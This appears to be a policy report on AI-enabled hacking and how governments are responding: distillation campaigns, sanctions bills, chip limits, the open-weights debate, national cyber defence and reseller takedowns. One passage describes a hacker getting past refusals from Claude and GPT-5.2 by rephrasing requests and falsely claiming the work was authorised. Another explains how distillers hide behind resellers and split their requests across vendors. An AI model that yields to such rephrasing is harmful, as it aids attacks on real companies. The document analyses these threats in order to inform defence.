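Only good security around a vendor's weights can prevent an exact copy. American vendors have invested heavily in this security, but it does nothing against distillation, as the Washington think tank CNAS points out in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), because a distiller never needs the weights. It also can't stop a rival from publishing its own model. Security is still worth the money, since a thief who took the weights would get the whole model, perhaps before its release.

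Distillation is harder to stop because each request looks like an ordinary customer's. A vendor can look at what a request asks for, who owns the account, where on the internet the request comes from, and how the account behaves over time. Resellers can disguise the last three. A distiller can also divide its requests among several vendors and the cloud companies that offer their models, so each company sees only part of the campaign. Amazon promises not to share its cloud customers' questions and answers with a model's developer, so Anthropic may see little of how people use Claude there.

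CNAS wants American companies to pool their clues in a shared database. Members would convert suspicious requests into hashes, short codes that match when the requests match but don't reveal the text. Technology companies already use this method to find copies of terrorist material. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing some information about distillation in the spring, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. But CNAS says uncertainty about American competition and privacy law slows this cooperation, and asks the government to clarify what companies may share. CyberScoop's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026) reports that a bipartisan bill introduced in October would have NIST, the US standards agency, write advice on resisting distillation.

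Blocking most of the requests may not be enough. CNAS cites an outside estimate that the 16 million exchanges Anthropic reported came to between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens. If vendors had blocked 95 per cent of the exchanges, between 7.5 billion and 20 billion tokens would still have got through. Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek used only 6.4 billion tokens of example solutions to train its R1 model.

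Vendors can also make each answer less useful to a copier. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic began preventing users from altering earlier parts of a conversation in October, which limits their ability to extract the model's reasoning. Nobody outside the company has measured how well this works.

### Sanctions and the American bill

Closing accounts doesn't deter a company that can easily get more. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from IAPS, another Washington think tank, argues that the developers that Anthropic and OpenAI accused must have known they were breaking the rules, and went ahead because the likely consequences were trivial compared with the value of what they took. CNAS found that one large reseller lists account bans among its ordinary running costs.

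The proposed Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would make distillation campaigns riskier for the companies behind them. The State Department would regularly assess these campaigns and publish a list of the companies responsible. The government would then have to decide whether each company belongs on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations to which Americans need a licence to export controlled goods. It could also freeze a company's assets. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in April 2026.

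Putting a company on the Entity List might not stop American vendors from letting it use their models over the internet, because the Commerce Department doesn't currently count that use as a controlled item. CNAS wants Congress to pass a second bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to close that gap. The June order against Anthropic relied on a broader reading of the same rules, and many lawyers doubted that reading.

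Other critics worry about whom the law would catch. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) reports the objection that the bill relies too heavily on breaches of a vendor's terms of service, which are private contracts that the vendor can rewrite at any time. Critics want the law to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. They also want the government to publish a summary of the evidence for each accusation, since the list could otherwise rest on what AI companies say about their competitors. The dispute over Kimi K3 illustrates this concern.

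Maldonado, in *The United States Needs a Strategic Response to Adversarial AI Distillation*, adds that a badly drafted law could criminalize researchers for running ordinary tests on a model. She supports a stronger legal framework but doubts that sanctions would do much if state-backed companies treat them as a cost of doing business.

American officials have so far relied on threats. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, wrote in July that sanctions "will be on the table", but by mid-October the government had put no Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation, according to Zhou. Commerce Department officials also raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. A US official quoted in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* said the Chinese side was open to acting where the conduct was theft of intellectual property but made no commitments.

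### Limits on computing power

Limits on chips may be having more effect than any of this. A US rule that took effect on 19 November covers overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. Some operators need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. Z.ai had expected to release GLM-5.5 in November, but VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that the model is late and that the rule could delay it to the first quarter of 2027 or beyond. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing.

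Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that action against distillation has most of its effect over the next few months, because developers use other models' answers mainly to refine a model they have already built. Limits on computing power affect the large training runs that produce the next generation. Uren (2026) had argued in May, in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, that chip controls were the most effective tool the US had. He cited DeepSeek, which delayed its V4 model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips.

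Slower releases would leave the best open-weight model further behind on average. If each new model is five months behind when released and a successor comes every six months, the best open-weight model is eight months behind on average. With a year between releases, the average is eleven months.

The evidence for the delays comes mostly from unnamed people close to the companies, who might blame American policy for problems with other causes. Chinese developers may also get around the rule by using the Nvidia chips they already own or Huawei's newer ones. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by VOA, calls 2027 the critical year for learning whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs. No chip rule affects the copies of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 that people have already downloaded.

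### Using the head start

Delay protects people only if somebody fixes flaws in the meantime. The Glasswing firms found flaws faster than volunteers could repair them, so funding repairs would probably help more now than building another model that finds bugs. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) reports that in June OpenAI and the security company Trail of Bits announced Patch the Planet, a scheme to improve open-source software. It is too new to have a track record, and such schemes can't help owners of products that nobody maintains.

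Vendors can also give more defenders early access to the strong models. They need to know who the defenders are, because filters can't tell a security test from a crime. For example, the lone hacker who attacked at least 14 companies with Claude and GPT-5.2 ran more than 1,000 sessions, in which GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of the rules and Claude Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, the hacker rephrased the request more mildly, insisted that the work was authorised, and got an answer. Uren concludes that only the user's intent separates a security test from a crime.

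A vendor that has already checked an organisation can relax its filters for that organisation while keeping them strict for users it has not checked. Woodward and Rogoyski propose schemes that would let national cyber security agencies, operators of critical infrastructure and incident responders in allied countries keep their access even when a government restricts everyone else's. Organisations would have to enrol before an attack.

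Every organisation that joins also adds staff and contractors through whom an outsider might get in, as happened with Mythos Preview. The organisations that pass the checks most easily are usually large and well run. A small water company might need the help more, but even with a model it would be unlikely to finish its repairs before attackers found a substitute.

### The dispute over publishing weights

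In July 2026, after reports that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, both sides of an old argument stated their positions within three days.

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the letter on Microsoft's site from more than 70 companies, has since gained many more signatures. The signatories accept that developers lose control of weights once they publish them and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they still oppose a ban. They argue that defenders need models comparable to the attackers'. They also say closed models are not safe by default, because they can be broken into or misused and can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that depending on a few of them creates single points of failure. Open weights, they add, let many researchers look for problems and build safeguards, as with open-source software.

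The argument about dependence is well supported. In June, one government letter cut off every customer's access to two models, and Hugging Face needed an open-weight model when closed ones refused to help. The comparison with open-source software is weaker, because users install software fixes to protect themselves, while an attacker has no reason to install a better safeguard.

Dario Amodei replied in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models* that the company had never asked for a ban. He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He thinks barring American businesses from using open-weight models would do little to stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He prefers to keep powerful chips out of China, act against industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests before any sufficiently capable model is released, open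 or closed.

Amodei also disputes the claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main example is biology, where an attacker might make a virus quickly while a defence takes years to produce and distribute. Hacking is less one-sided, since a software maker can sometimes send a fix to every customer within days. But WannaCry showed that customers can take a long time to install a fix, and owners of unsupported machines never get one.

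AISI notes that users can run open-weight models privately and adapt them, and its own researchers rely on them for some safety work. But it says that openly releasing a model that is very good at hacking creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". It does not call for a ban. It thinks that measures in training, safeguards, auditing and access could together reduce the risk considerably, though none guarantees safety.

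Both sides have commercial interests. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that Nvidia gains from every additional model because each one creates demand for its chips. Shepard and Eastland's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* reports that David Sacks has accused Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, of lobbying to hobble Chinese competitors. OpenAI, which also earns its money from closed models, signed the letter, but Woodward and Rogoyski say it was not among the original signatories and was arguing the opposite in Washington that week.

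Neither side wants a ban, and both want narrow rules against unlawful copying. They disagree more about mandatory testing. Sacks calls it "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. He expects queues of models waiting for approval and a handicap against China, which would not adopt the same rules, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). Amodei would exempt less capable models, which should shorten the queue, but he accepts that testing has to be global, and include China, to work. He thinks this may be possible, at least for biological weapons, but there is no comparable prospect for hacking.

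The Kimi K3 case shows that testing a model achieves little when the testers cannot act on the results. The British and American institutes published their results on 23 July, including K3's one complete attack on a simulated company network. Moonshot published the weights four days later. The institutes gave defenders a short warning, but they could not delay the release, and neither government had authority over Moonshot.

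### Basic security and old equipment

In June the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, told organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren agrees and goes further, calling the attempt to keep dangerous models from criminals "an unwinnable battle". He thinks governments should focus on tightening security and prepare for a time when anybody can run a model as strong as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer.

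That probably understates the value of restrictions, which still seem to delay the hardest attacks. But security work, unlike restrictions, helps against both weak and strong models. In the earlier invented example, 150 of 1,000 organisations had a basic weakness, and a cheap agent got into 120 organisations while a frontier model got into 235. If 100 of the 150 repaired their weakness and became as hard to attack as the organisations that never had it, the cheap agent would get into 40 and the frontier model into 145.

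The NCSC thought good basic security would also have stopped nearly all the real AI-assisted attacks it saw in the autumn. But organisations have had years to follow this advice. The NCSC's Richard Horne blames underspending. "For decades, we have collectively got away with doing tech on the cheap," he said, according to ITPro. The agency recommends starting with Cyber Essentials, a government-backed standard that covers the basic protections.

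British ministers have mostly relied on persuasion. Wired-Gov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that the government sent business leaders an open letter about AI and hacking in April. Companies can also sign a voluntary pledge to improve their security, but ITPro counted 60 signatories, a tiny share of the country's businesses. Owners who ignored free advice before AI attacks became common may not act unless the law requires it or customers refuse to buy from them.

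The owner of equipment that no longer gets fixes can replace it, disconnect it from the internet, or put it on a separate network where an intruder who gets into an office computer can't reach it. Replacement removes the flaw for good but may mean stopping a factory or a water pump. Disconnection is cheaper and quicker, and it works whether or not anyone has found the flaw, but the owner has to know the machine exists and can no longer control it remotely.

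Suspected cyberattacks on refrigeration systems have affected more than 40 supermarkets in seven European countries, and ITPro reports warnings that thousands of similar systems remain exposed to the internet. Shops, factories and hospitals may never have thought of a refrigerator as part of their computer security, so telling them which machines are visible from the internet could help.

### Shared national defences

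Smaller organisations can't do all this alone, and Britain is trying to do some of it centrally. The NCSC and the government's science department announced a national Cyber Shield in July. In their plan, some AI agents would search systems for weaknesses while others detect and contain intruders and fix problems automatically. FutureScot lists six abilities that the scheme needs:

1. AI that is reliable enough for owners to let it change their systems in real time.
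2. Agents that each organisation controls but that can cooperate nationally.
3. Automatic discovery and repair of weaknesses.
4. Rapid sharing of what one organisation detects with the others.
5. Scanning of the country's critical networks from outside.
6. Automatic countermeasures on a national scale, such as blocking malicious web addresses.

The last three extend what governments and companies already do, so they could probably start soon. The first is much harder, and the planners say that some of the six need more research. An agent that wrongly isolates a hospital server could cause the same disruption as an attack, and one mistaken block on a national list could cut off a harmless website for millions of people.

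States have acted before on machines they don't own. In June Dutch police removed malware from 14,971 websites that criminals were using to spread more of it, and Canada's intelligence service got a court warrant to clean infected routers and other devices across the country, Uren reports. Both operations dealt with infections that investigators had already identified, so they don't show that an AI agent can decide for itself what to remove.

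The government has set aside £60 million for the first phase of the shield and £70 million for a centre to find weaknesses across infrastructure and the wider economy. The Cyber Monitoring Centre estimated the loss from the attack on Jaguar Land Rover at £1.9 billion, so the spending could pay for itself if it prevented one such attack. But it can't fix every old system in the country, and owners would still have to act on the warnings they receive.

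### Pursuing hosts and resellers

Most people who misuse large open-weight models need someone else's computers, because owning enough of them costs so much. In July the Little Tech Association, a group of start-ups, wrote to the US government that people will usually use the largest models through hosting companies, even when the weights are public. Woodward and Rogoyski note that hosts can check identities, keep logs and limit use. Hosts can therefore restore some of the control that a developer gives up by publishing weights, if they want to or the law requires it.

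Resellers have less reason to cooperate, since their business is hiding their customers. CNAS recommends putting them on the Entity List, warning banks about payments to them, and asking police in Hong Kong, Singapore and elsewhere for help. Because resellers often close and reopen under a new name, CNAS also wants vendors to look more closely at any newcomer that shares staff, servers or payment channels with a listed reseller.

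Operation Endgame, a series of international police raids on criminal computer services since 2024, suggests that takedowns can hinder criminals even when the services return. Police disrupted Bumblebee, a tool for planting other malicious programs, in May 2024, and it was back by October. SystemBC returned within three months, and DanaBot within six. But criminals had to spend time and money changing their tools, and the security company Proofpoint found that the raids made them more suspicious of one another and pickier about their customers. The takedowns of pirated Cobalt Strike servers also coincided with a large fall in use over two years.

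Much depends on how often police repeat their raids, which Uren compares to mowing a lawn. A service that needs four months to recover and then runs for eight before the next raid is offline a third of the time. If it runs for only two months before the next raid, it is offline two-thirds of the time.

Raids can't reach a model on an attacker's own machine, and small models that can find known weaknesses run on modest hardware. Some resellers are in places where the authorities won't help. In December 2024, Microsoft sued the operators of a service that sold stolen access to AI models, and the named defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and Britain.

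### Countries without a frontier developer

Most governments can neither build a frontier model nor decide who may use one. Woodward and Rogoyski propose four ways these governments can reduce the risk of losing access. They also recommend basic security, which they think is a better use of a small budget.

| Proposal | What a government would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed access | Agree with the supplying country on published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and remedies | The supplier may break the promise in a crisis |
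| Models run at home | Run open-weight or licensed models for public services and infrastructure on computers in the country | The chips still come from abroad |
| Open weights as insurance | Store lawfully obtained weights and practise switching to them | The stored model ages |
| Pooled regional capacity | Share computers and staff with other countries | Members may all need them at once |

The guarantee would resemble agreements on energy or defence supplies. It might have helped in June, when allied countries got no notice and no exemption. But Woodward and Rogoyski point out that allies never fully trusted American assurances about satellite navigation, so they advise organisations to use at least two independent suppliers, preferably in different countries, with an open-weight model as a third option, and to rehearse switching between them. If access were withdrawn, a hospital that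 had rehearsed would still have a model to use, though a weaker one.

Running models domestically costs far less than training them, but it makes a country only partly independent. In a CNAS index, about 70 per cent of the national AI projects tracked had a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners were American. Small countries can afford more by pooling resources. The EU plans four or five shared centres with about 100,000 chips each, though one American company already runs some 550,000 chips at a single site.

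The insurance depends heavily on China, because its companies make the strongest open-weight models. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that Beijing could restrict future releases, for example if somebody used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. Washington could also bar American companies from using Chinese models, or press its allies to stop using them. And the new limits on computing might slow releases even if nobody decides to stop them.

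If the releases stopped, the stored weights would keep working but fall behind. AISI estimated in February that the time horizons of the best models on hacking tasks were doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a stored model six months behind could manage tasks about 40 per cent as long as the frontier could, and a year later about 7 per cent. It would still be good enough for routine defensive work, but a poor guide to what the newest models could do to the country's networks.

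Attackers who rely on downloaded models would also fall behind, offsetting some of the loss, but spies who develop their own models and criminals who buy stolen access to closed ones would not. The government would then need its guarantee of access more and have less bargaining power, because a country can more easily refuse a supplier's terms when it can switch to a good open-weight model.

A regional group could respond by training a replacement model. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 would cost less than ten million in 2026. If the group already had the computers and staff, its members could share the cost of training an older generation of model. Hiring staff takes longer than raising money, so a government that waits until the last open release to start hiring would have nobody to do the work.
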